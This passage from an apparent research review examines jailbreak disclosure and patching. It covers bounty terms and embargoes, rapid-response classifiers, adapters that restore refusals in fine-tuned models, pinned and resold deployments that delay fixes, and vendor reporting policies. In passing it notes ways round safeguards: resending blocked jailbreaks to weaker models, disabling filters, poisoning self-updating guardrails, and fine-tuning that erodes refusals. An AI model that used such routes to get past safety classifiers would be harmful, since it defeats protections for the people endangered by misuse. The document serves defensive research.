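0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, and offers paying customers "hundreds of days of early access". A subscriber could test its product and add a filter while other deployers still don't know about the jailbreak. 0DIN also provides a free scanner with 179 tests, which gives those deployers some protection.

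Kannan and Telang worried about a company that gains by leaking flaws, whereas 0DIN may gain by publishing late, because it can charge for early access to a report only while the report stays hidden. The number of hidden reports does not show that 0DIN delays publication for profit, since many of those jailbreaks may still work on major models. An independent rule for when to publish would remove the doubt. A publicly funded buyer could also give every deployer the same warning, although each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

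### Whether secrecy and low pay drive finders away

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current bounties leave people who find jailbreaks with two bad choices: signing an NDA that may silence them indefinitely or publishing on X. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without a legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks, some finders may sell them to criminals.

The argument is plausible, but their evidence supports only part of it. They point to largely critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. Some commenters objected to the NDA, and others to the lack of recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission. One wrote that the work was within their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many skilled finders stay away or what those people do with their jailbreaks instead.

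The evidence that NDAs cause public posting is weaker. Many people who post jailbreaks may want attention and would post them whatever the terms. The closest case Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is a researcher who published six software flaws in Microsoft products. They present it as a warning about vendors that make legal threats or break good-faith commitments, rather than about low pay or NDAs. For sales to criminals, they cite Anthropic's reasoning about incentives but no recorded sale.

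Low pay and secrecy may deter different people. Someone who wants recognition might report a jailbreak for free if allowed to publish, while someone considering a criminal sale might care only about the price. Doubling the reward but keeping the NDA would do little for the first person. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no NDA and lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

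Comparing how many good reports came from that programme and from Anthropic's paid weapons bounty would roughly indicate which terms work better, although the two cover different subjects and probably attract different people. A provider could get a clearer answer by randomly offering some applicants a larger reward with a permanent NDA, and others a smaller reward with the right to publish a general description after the fix. It could then compare how many in each group accept and how many useful jailbreaks they report.

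## Experiments on fixing jailbreaks and carrying the fixes to fine-tuned models

Reporting a jailbreak protects users only if the provider can then fix it. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a provider can usually block a known jailbreak within about a day by retraining a classifier, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. It is much less clear whether a fix still works after someone fine-tunes the model, or whether one fix can protect many derived models.

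### Training a classifier on a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken some leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that providers monitor for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, instead of relying on a model that resists every attack.

In their best method, the provider starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. The provider trains an input classifier on the original, the imitations and a set of harmless requests. It then adjusts the threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks a request, to keep the overall refusal rate about the same.

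The imitations help the classifier recognise the attack's approach, not just one prompt's wording. After the update, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set.

Peng and colleagues tested six types of jailbreak on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the classifier learned from one example of each type, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for altered versions. The second figure is a better guide to what happens after a real fix, because attackers change a jailbreak once it stops working. It may still be too optimistic, since the researchers chose the alterations in advance and did not let attackers adapt to the new classifier. Even so, the result supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument against Google that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from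 a few examples.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection of chats, which probably made the classifier look better than it would in a new product.

Fast patching is also less suited to cases where a single answer could do serious damage, because the damage may come before the provider has an example to learn from. Peng and colleagues expect it to work better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests first. In either case, the provider has to notice the jailbreak, through its own monitoring or an outside report.

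### The cost in refused requests

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so it can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and retraining. In 2025 these classifiers increased refusals on its chat service by 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a design that uses less compute. A probe, which is a very small classifier, checks every conversation using the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

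The table compares this production system with three others that Anthropic tested. A high-risk jailbreak is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
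| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million, and some of those are presumably harmful. This is far below the 2025 figure, but the new design explains only part of the drop. The previous-generation system in the table already refused 0.073%, after Anthropic set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats.

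The evidence that the production system is harder to break is weaker than it appears in the table, because testers made fewer attempts against it. At the previous generation's rate, they would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a larger classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

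All these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary work. In cybersecurity, harmless and harmful requests look more alike, so refusals may block more legitimate work, as with the classifier Anthropic deployed for Fable 5.

### Guardrails that update themselves

Deployers can partly automate rapid response with classifiers they add themselves, often called guardrails. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training examples, remove many that the current guardrail already handles well, retrain the guardrail and test it on new and old threats.

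A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats, some of which were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Users wait longer than 24 hours for protection because someone first has to notice the threat and each new version has to pass a release review.

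About half of the generated examples are harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they include ordinary requests written in the same style as the attack, which trains the guardrail not to block a request for its style alone. This seems to work. Before retraining, the guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterward, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. For requests about gambling, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, while false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. These rates cover only requests that resemble the threat, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's figure, which is a share of all traffic.

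Some designs, such as *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), leave out the human step. AdaptiveGuard is a small guardrail that flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, and its performance on familiar prompts barely changed. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it did not react to two of the new harmful topics because the requests looked like ordinary traffic.

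*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for newly published jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, without human involvement. Such a guardrail cannot find jailbreaks that are under embargo, so a longer embargo would delay protection for deployers who depend on the guardrail. Automatic learning also lets attackers try to plant misleading examples, which is one reason Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each threat.

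Passing an automatic test does not guarantee that a repair helps. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) examines 79 classifier repairs that had passed such a test. The repaired classifier caught more harmful requests in 44 cases, the same number in 27 and fewer in 8. It blocked more harmless requests in 25 cases, always by less than one percentage point. Each comparison used only 300 labelled requests, so chance could explain many of the small changes in either direction.

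### What fine-tuning does to a fix

A provider can still screen a fine-tuned model's traffic with a classifier that uses only text, so a fix to the classifier should keep working after fine-tuning. A probe is less portable because it uses the model's activations, which change when the weights change.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer or further-trained version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, in the worst case rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test it fell by at least half, so the probe had become more permissive than its operator intended.

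The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check of ranking alone would miss the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to the target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. This takes little effort, but the operator has to repeat it for every derivative and every new version of the weights.

Refusals learned in safety training are harder to preserve. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that fine-tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when the training data is harmless. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change can undo it.

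Han and Takahashi's own measurements are more mixed. They compared 12 public models with the two safety-trained models they were derived from, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On average, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points lower than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on resisting harmful requests and 4.8 points lower on resisting cyber misuse.

One of those eight is Meta's original Llama model from before safety training, so its low scores are not evidence of the effects of fine-tuning. Without it, the average losses are 3.1 points for harmful requests and 0.6 for cyber misuse. Six of the other seven scored lower than the aligned base on resisting harmful requests, but four of the seven scored higher on resisting cyber misuse.

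The four Qwen models lost no resistance to harmful requests on average, though one trained for coding lost 13.5 points. Their main problem was that they refused too many harmless requests, which lowered their score for accepting such requests by an average of 20.1 points.

A derivative's purpose did not reliably indicate how safe it was. Among the seven Llama derivatives, the one whose score fell most had been trained on a content-safety dataset, while a model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal did not work well or the score measures refusals crudely. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so their averages do not show how much damage fine-tuning does across all public models.

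Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that derivatives also tend to inherit their base model's weaknesses. A deployer's model could therefore keep the base model's flaws but lose some of its refusals. None of these experiments patched one jailbreak in a base model, fine-tuned the model and retried the jailbreak, so they do not show how often a specific fix survives fine-tuning.

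### One adapter for a family of models

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) is a single fix for all models that share a base model, meant for deployers that lack the resources to repeat the safety training.

The method relies on earlier findings that a model's activations differ fairly consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can treat this difference as a direction and strengthen it. Han and Takahashi estimate the direction once, from the aligned base model. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations just before it starts to answer, and average each group. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1 to get the direction *v*. Estimating *v* takes a minute or two on one GPU for the small models.

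The next step turns *v* into a small change to the weights. If *W* is one of the base's weight matrices and *k* is the strength of the repair, the change is

Δ*W* = *kv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

In the base model, this multiplies the part of the matrix's output along *v* by 1 + *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. In a derivative, it adds *k* times what the base model's matrix would have produced along *v* for the same input. In the main version, each layer has its own direction, and *k* is 0.2 for the small models.

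The change takes little space because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the adapter stores 4,000 numbers instead of 4 million. A deployer can attach it to any model with the same base, without further training, and remove it if it causes problems.

Han and Takahashi tested the two aligned bases and the 12 other models. They also ran smaller tests on two larger families of five models each. The tests used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. They used about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark to find the direction and the rest for testing. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote.

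The table gives average scores for the small models. The column for harmless requests measures whether a model answers safe prompts that may look sensitive.

| Models | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, aligned base | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama, other models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
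| The same, with SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, aligned base | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen, other models | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, with SDA | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

On the Llama models, SDA more than restored the lost resistance to harmful requests and recovered about 60% of the lost resistance to cyber misuse, but it made the models slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. On the Qwen models, it improved both kinds of resistance but slightly worsened their main problem, excessive refusal.

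These levels of safety are modest. Even with SDA, the Llama models complied with about 41% of harmful prompts, according to the judges. Three of the eight had a lower average score with the adapter than without it, so a deployer cannot assume it will help a particular model.

The side effects were larger in the bigger models. On four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SDA raised resistance to harmful requests by 1.3 points, resistance to cyber misuse by 3.9 and general ability by 1.6, but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.4. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the two kinds of resistance by 5.6 and 3.1 points, but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, and the average score fell slightly.

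Some of this reluctance to answer harmless requests may be avoidable. Han and Takahashi tried using general instructions instead of harmless benchmark prompts to find the direction. Two models that SDA had made less willing to answer harmless requests then became more willing than they were without SDA, but resistance to harmful requests improved less in one of them.

A more basic problem is that the three judges all gave the same label only 22.4% of the time. Since each label has two options, three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. For the Llama models, two of the judges' labels, each taken alone, show no gain in resistance to harmful requests, while the third's show a gain of 12.1 points. On a sample of cyber prompts, a separate AI judge agreed with the majority 52.5% of the time. Han and Takahashi treat the exact sizes of the gains as uncertain, but with this much disagreement,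 it is hard to be confident even that the small gains are real.

### How SafetyLock and RESTA compare

Two earlier methods also reuse one repair across many derivatives. SafetyLock adjusts the model's activations each time it generates an answer, without changing the weights. RESTA changes the weights, as SDA does, but its change is as large as the model. RESTA computes this change by subtracting a deliberately unsafe version of the aligned base from the aligned base. Han and Takahashi tested all three methods on the same eight Llama models. The table shows the change in points from the unrepaired models.

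| Method | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

RESTA has the same average gain as SDA and does not make the models refuse harmless requests more often, so it may be the better choice for a deployer whose customers already complain about refusals. SDA is easier to distribute and remove. SafetyLock protected best against cyber misuse, but it made the models refuse harmless requests much more often and substantially reduced their general ability.

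According to Han and Takahashi, SafetyLock's developers reported cutting harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% on models they had fine-tuned themselves. The much smaller gain here suggests that such results may not carry over to other people's models. However, each method ran at one fixed strength, and SafetyLock might do better at a lower one.

### General refusals and specific jailbreaks

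The SDA results are evidence that one adapter can partly restore a general tendency to refuse across several derivatives, but not that an adapter can fix a particular jailbreak. Some of the benchmarks contain jailbreak prompts, but these are fixed public collections, and the direction comes from a broad mix of harmful requests. A model could refuse more of those prompts and still comply when someone uses a newly reported technique. Han and Takahashi do not claim that SDA resists attackers who adapt to it or who have access to the weights.

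Peng et al. and Ming et al. started with examples of particular jailbreak techniques and showed that a retrained classifier could block those techniques and some variants. A deployer who runs the model without the classifier loses that protection.

An adapter made from examples of one reported jailbreak might combine the advantages of both, but none of these experiments tested this. Attackers could also study a published adapter, as they study software patches. Han and Takahashi already plan to release their general adapters in stages, after a review for misuse, because the same methods can weaken refusals.

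The evidence that an updated text classifier can close a newly reported jailbreak in a fine-tuned model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an adapter can. An adapter is better suited to a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals for all kinds of harmful requests, and the deployer should test it on that model first, including on harmless requests.

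## Observations of wrapped, resold and version-pinned deployments

After retraining a classifier or model, a provider still has to get the update into products that other companies run. Documentation from providers and cloud companies is fairly clear about which updates arrive automatically, but there is much less data on how many deployers stay on old versions.

### How long a deployer can stay on an old version

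Naming a model ID in each request pins a product to one fixed set of weights. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used IDs without dates, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, and says it is a common misconception that these point to the latest version. Some older Claude models also had an alias that pointed to the newest dated version, so a deployer used to aliases could wrongly expect to receive retrained weights automatically.

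OpenAI does offer a model name, chat-latest, that points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on November 24, 2026. A deployer that uses this name gets new weights automatically, but OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for finished products.

Pinned versions can last for years. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a retirement, and the company's five announcements in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 just over two years after the date in its ID, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. OpenAI will serve an August 2024 version of GPT-4o until January 14, 2027, which is 29 months after the version's date. OpenAI announced that shutdown three months ahead instead of the usual six, and the notice doesn't give a reason. Some customers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date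 by arranging dedicated capacity.

| Platform | How new weights reach a pinned product | Notice | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Deployer changes the model ID | At least 60 days before retirement | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's API | Deployer changes the model ID | Usually at least 6 months before retirement | Requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since September 7, 2026 | Deployer migrates | Usually 6 months before retirement, 45 days for some models | Requests fail |
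| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Automatically, unless the deployer opts out | At least 2 weeks before a new default version | Automatic update, or errors for those who opted out |

Microsoft says customers can set a deployment to upgrade to each new default version, upgrade only when its current version retires, or never upgrade automatically. The first policy is the closest that model weights come to Chrome's silent updates. Microsoft tells teams to keep an inventory of every deployment's model, version and upgrade policy, and warns that they cannot plan a controlled migration without one. A deployer with no inventory would also struggle to tell which of its products a reported jailbreak affects.

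Resellers often keep a model available after its provider retires it. Anthropic's API dropped Claude Sonnet 3.5 on October 28, 2025, but Snowflake, a data company that resells models, kept it for five more months, until March 31, 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*. Snowflake's retirement date for Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 68 days after Anthropic's. Amazon set the same date as Snowflake for Sonnet 3.7, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, and told customers to move to Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's own platforms dropped seven months later.

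Retirement schedules can differ within one cloud. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and only the first follows Anthropic's retirement dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms on Bedrock, while most models there have their own dates.

Some products let their customers choose the model, which adds another step. The automation company Make told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their workflows would fail unless they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 themselves.

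### Which safeguards cover pinned, resold and fine-tuned models

A deployer cannot use pinning to avoid a stricter classifier, but some models have fewer safeguards to update. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models whose classifiers can decline a request, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic still offers, are not on the list. An improved classifier for the listed models may therefore not protect a product pinned to Opus 4.8.

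Anthropic also tells developers that they can usually get an answer by sending a refused request to another Claude model. This helps customers when the classifier blocks a harmless request. But a deployer that automates the retry may also pass a blocked jailbreak to a model with weaker safeguards. The risk is lower if the second model is less capable, because its answer would help an attacker less.

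OpenAI applies additional automated safeguards to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, so an older model rated below those levels does not get them. Customers with zero data retention, whose traffic OpenAI does not store, face an extra check that can block individual requests, which partly makes up for the missing records. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which can hold back an answer while they run.

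Fable 5 comes with its classifiers on cloud platforms. AWS describes classifiers on Bedrock that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology content, and Microsoft describes additional classifiers for requests and answers on Foundry. This confirms that the safeguard is present, but not that each cloud runs the latest version. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the clouds separately from its own platforms.

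Monitoring varies more, and the rules have changed within months. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic. After Anthropic withdrew the model, InfoQ (2026) explained how teams that had turned on sharing could restore the default of zero retention. Anthropic now says that retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud, but it requires at least 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models on every platform.

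These records have gaps. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier flags. If the classifier misses a jailbreak, AWS has no record of that traffic to search when someone later reports the technique. Some large customers can also use Fable 5 on Bedrock with zero retention until December 31, 2026.

Anthropic plans to let those customers keep their logs in their own storage while it runs the detection, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Wells Fargo, a bank that helped shape the arrangement, says it needs this split to meet its obligations. If the arrangement works on the clouds as planned, Anthropic could look for new jailbreaks there without holding the logs.

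Fine-tuned models get their main safety test before deployment. OpenAI and Microsoft both test each new fine-tuned model for harmful answers, and Microsoft also screens the training data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. This is only one report, but a deployer that retrains a model to remove a jailbreak could also find that the new model fails the safety tests.

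Bedrock's rules create a larger problem. Once Amazon schedules a base model for retirement, customers can no longer fine-tune it, but they can keep running their existing derivatives and create new deployments of them. For up to six months, a deployer could therefore put a flawed derivative into more products without being able to retrain it on Bedrock. This period can be longer for models launched before September 2026, which remain available for at least six months according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

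Hosted derivatives can also form chains, because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. Every derivative in a chain shuts down when its base model does. For GPT-4.1, that will happen on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs.

### Why deployers put off updates

The most obvious reason is that a new model may refuse more of the requests a deployer's customers make. AWS warns that Fable 5's refusal rates are "materially higher than on previous Claude models" and advises deployers to treat refusals as a normal part of how their product operates. If a coding tool handles 100,000 harmless requests a day and a new model refuses an extra 0.5% of them, the tool's customers get 500 more refusals a day. Most of the harm from an unfixed jailbreak, however, may fall on people who aren't the deployer's customers.

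Refusals can also break software. A Fable 5 refusal has the same status code as a successful request, so a program that checks only for error codes may treat it as an ordinary answer. If the classifier interrupts an answer on Bedrock, the deployer pays for the text already generated.

New weights also come with changes unrelated to safety. Many programs set the temperature parameter, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any setting other than the default, so a product that worked with Sonnet 4.5 could return errors as soon as its deployer switched to the recommended replacement. AWS notes that refusal behaviour differs even between versions in the same model family. A deployer therefore has to repeat its tests for each version, including those of its own system prompt.

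Privacy promises can also delay an update. A company that has told its clients that nobody will store their data cannot simply switch to a model with mandatory 30-day retention. It may choose an older model for reasons unrelated to refusals, and so go without the newer model's classifiers.

Deployers cannot delay a provider's classifier update, but they control some of the cloud company's filters. Microsoft lets customers turn off content filtering for individual deployments of some hosted models, either when they create the deployment or later. A deployer facing complaints about a strict filter could turn it off within minutes, while moving to a model with better safety training might take weeks of testing.

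### How much use goes to older models and derivatives

*OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026) reports that GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT's menu. This figure is a poor guide to wrapped deployments because ChatGPT users were offered newer models, whereas a product that calls the API keeps using its pinned version until somebody edits the code. OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API for 11 months after removing it from the menu, which suggests that enough deployers still depended on it to justify keeping it available.

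Even a small share of traffic on old models can matter, because an attacker needs only one product that still runs the vulnerable version. The share is therefore a better measure of how many ordinary users lack a fix than of whether a determined attacker can avoid the fix.

For open-weight models, Han and Takahashi give a partial count of derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They ranked text models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, dating from after September 2024, by number of derivatives. Four base models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, had about 2,700 tagged derivatives in total, an average of nearly 700 each.

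The true number of derivatives could be much higher than 2,700, because the count depends on tags and leaves out models that companies never upload. But many of those counted may be experiments that nobody runs. Han and Takahashi used keywords to cut the list to about 1,300, then had a language model check whether each description covered the derivative's task, training method, data and safety.

They did not measure how well people maintain these models. A researcher could record when the base model's developer releases new weights, then count how many derivatives' maintainers update their weights or switch to the new base over the next six months. Weighting the results by downloads would keep abandoned experiments from dominating them, though downloads are an imperfect measure of use because one download can serve a million users or none.

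### Chatbots sold for crime

Some deployers are criminals who sell chatbots built on jailbroken models, and they want the fix to fail. The provider's options depend on which model the chatbot uses.

If the chatbot calls a hosted model, the provider can block the jailbreak with a new classifier and close the seller's account. Blocking individual users is less useful because it depends on the seller's cooperation. OpenAI can permanently block the identifier that a deployer attaches to an end user, but it relies on the deployer to stop that person from opening a new account. A criminal seller would have no reason to stop them and could invent new identifiers. OpenAI would have to cut off the seller's whole organisation, and the seller might still return under another name.

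If the seller buys access through a cloud company, that company may have to act instead of the model's provider. On Bedrock, Amazon can suspend a customer that breaks its rules or doesn't answer its questions, and it holds the retained traffic that would serve as evidence. The model's provider might know the jailbreak well but be unable to see who is selling it.

If the chatbot runs on downloaded weights, the model's developer can't update a safeguard or close an account, so investigators should first establish which model it uses. If it starts refusing requests just after a provider updates a classifier, that suggests it uses that provider's model. The time until it answers those requests again would also show how long the fix held against someone with a financial reason to get around it.

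### How to measure the spread of a fix

The rules above set limits on how quickly fixes can reach deployments, but measuring the actual speed requires traffic records or repeated tests.

The easiest data to start with are the provider's own records. Anthropic already lets each customer export its usage by model. A provider could add up the same data across customers each week and publish the share of requests that still go to old weights after a safer version comes out. It should also publish the share of deployers still using the old weights, because one large customer that updates quickly can hide thousands of small ones that don't. The results would be comparable to Rescorla's curve for OpenSSL servers.

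Researchers cannot tell from usage records whether a fix works, so they would also need to retest a jailbreak across products. They could start with a reported jailbreak that the provider has not yet fixed, and try it on products that reach the same model through the provider's API and each major cloud. The sample should also include hosted fine-tuned models and, if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, public copies of that model. They would repeat the test 1, 7, 30 and 90 days after the fix, using the original prompt and variants. They would also have to record the details that developers asked for when Longpre and colleagues consulted them, such as the version and access route.

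The number of attempts each product needs depends on how often the jailbreak worked before the fix. If it worked half the time, ten failures in a row are strong evidence that something has changed. If it worked only 5% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen about 60% of the time without a fix, and the researchers would need 59 straight failures to get that chance below 5%.

Pinned models make it easier to tell why a jailbreak's success rate changed. Because the weights behind a Claude ID stay the same, a lasting drop in the success rate on that ID must come from a classifier or another part of the system around the model. Sending harmless requests alongside the jailbreak would show how much of the drop comes from a filter that refuses more requests of every kind.

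The researchers would need the providers' permission, partly because repeated dangerous requests can get an account suspended, and a suspension could look like a successful fix. With the providers' help, the researchers could also notify a random half of the deployers on the day of the fix and the rest a month later, much as the Heartbleed researchers did with server operators. Comparing the two groups would show whether deployers are slow because they don't know about the fix or because they have decided to wait.

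## Surveys of vendors' reporting rules

Outsiders find many jailbreaks, and a provider can fix only the ones it knows about. Each company writes its own rules for where outsiders can send a report and what they may say afterwards. Surveys of these rules show that most AI vendors either have no reporting channel or have a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws. Of the few vendors that mention jailbreaks, most refuse reports of them.

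### The policies of 264 AI vendors

The largest survey is by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took vendors from product lists kept by the market research company Gartner, in nine categories such as model providers, generative AI apps and coding assistants. For each vendor, they looked for a policy on its website, on bug-bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts.

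The survey found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. It may have missed some, but someone trying to report a jailbreak would probably miss them too. About 40% of vendors ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or similar contact.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the passages and agreed closely, and one of them labelled the rest. The table shows how many times policies included or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

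| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that harm themselves or their customers, and are less willing to accept reports of flaws that produce bad content. However, only 11 of the 264 vendors mentioned jailbreaks by name, and a vendor that accepts reports of harmful output might accept jailbreaks under that heading.

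Piao and colleagues also sorted all the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain their rules, 29 that add AI to their existing rules, 8 that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 whose own policies don't mention AI, 49 that use a bounty platform with a field for AI flaws but don't say whether they accept them |
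| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no channel, 7 that refuse AI reports |

The names of the profiles can mislead. Google is one of the nine most supportive vendors, yet it excludes jailbreaks. Nearly all the restrictive vendors have no reporting channel, which may reflect a young company's lack of staff more than a decision about AI. Silent vendors may still act on reports. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them.

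The counts also don't quite agree. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 vendors that mention AI, not 48. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

### Why Google and others exclude jailbreaks

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Google gave two reasons specific to jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

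The first of these is an old position. Google's earlier criteria, which appear in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, already excluded bad content that users produce in their own sessions. This exclusion makes sense for conventional security flaws, where the usual victim is another user whose account or data the attacker reaches. But if someone gets help from a model with a weapon or a cyberattack, the victims are outside the session.

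Google continued to exclude jailbreaks from rewards when it launched a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company still encourages people to report jailbreaks, but says a reward programme is not the right way to handle them because fixes require long-term effort.

The experiments by Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google is probably right that no fix will stop every jailbreak, but a report that leads to a partial fix is still useful to a provider.

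Google has a better case against paying for every jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate that universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro are cheap to find. If Google paid thousands of dollars for each one, people could profit by submitting slight variations of the same technique. This is a reason to limit rewards, perhaps to one per technique, but an unpaid reporting channel would not have this problem.

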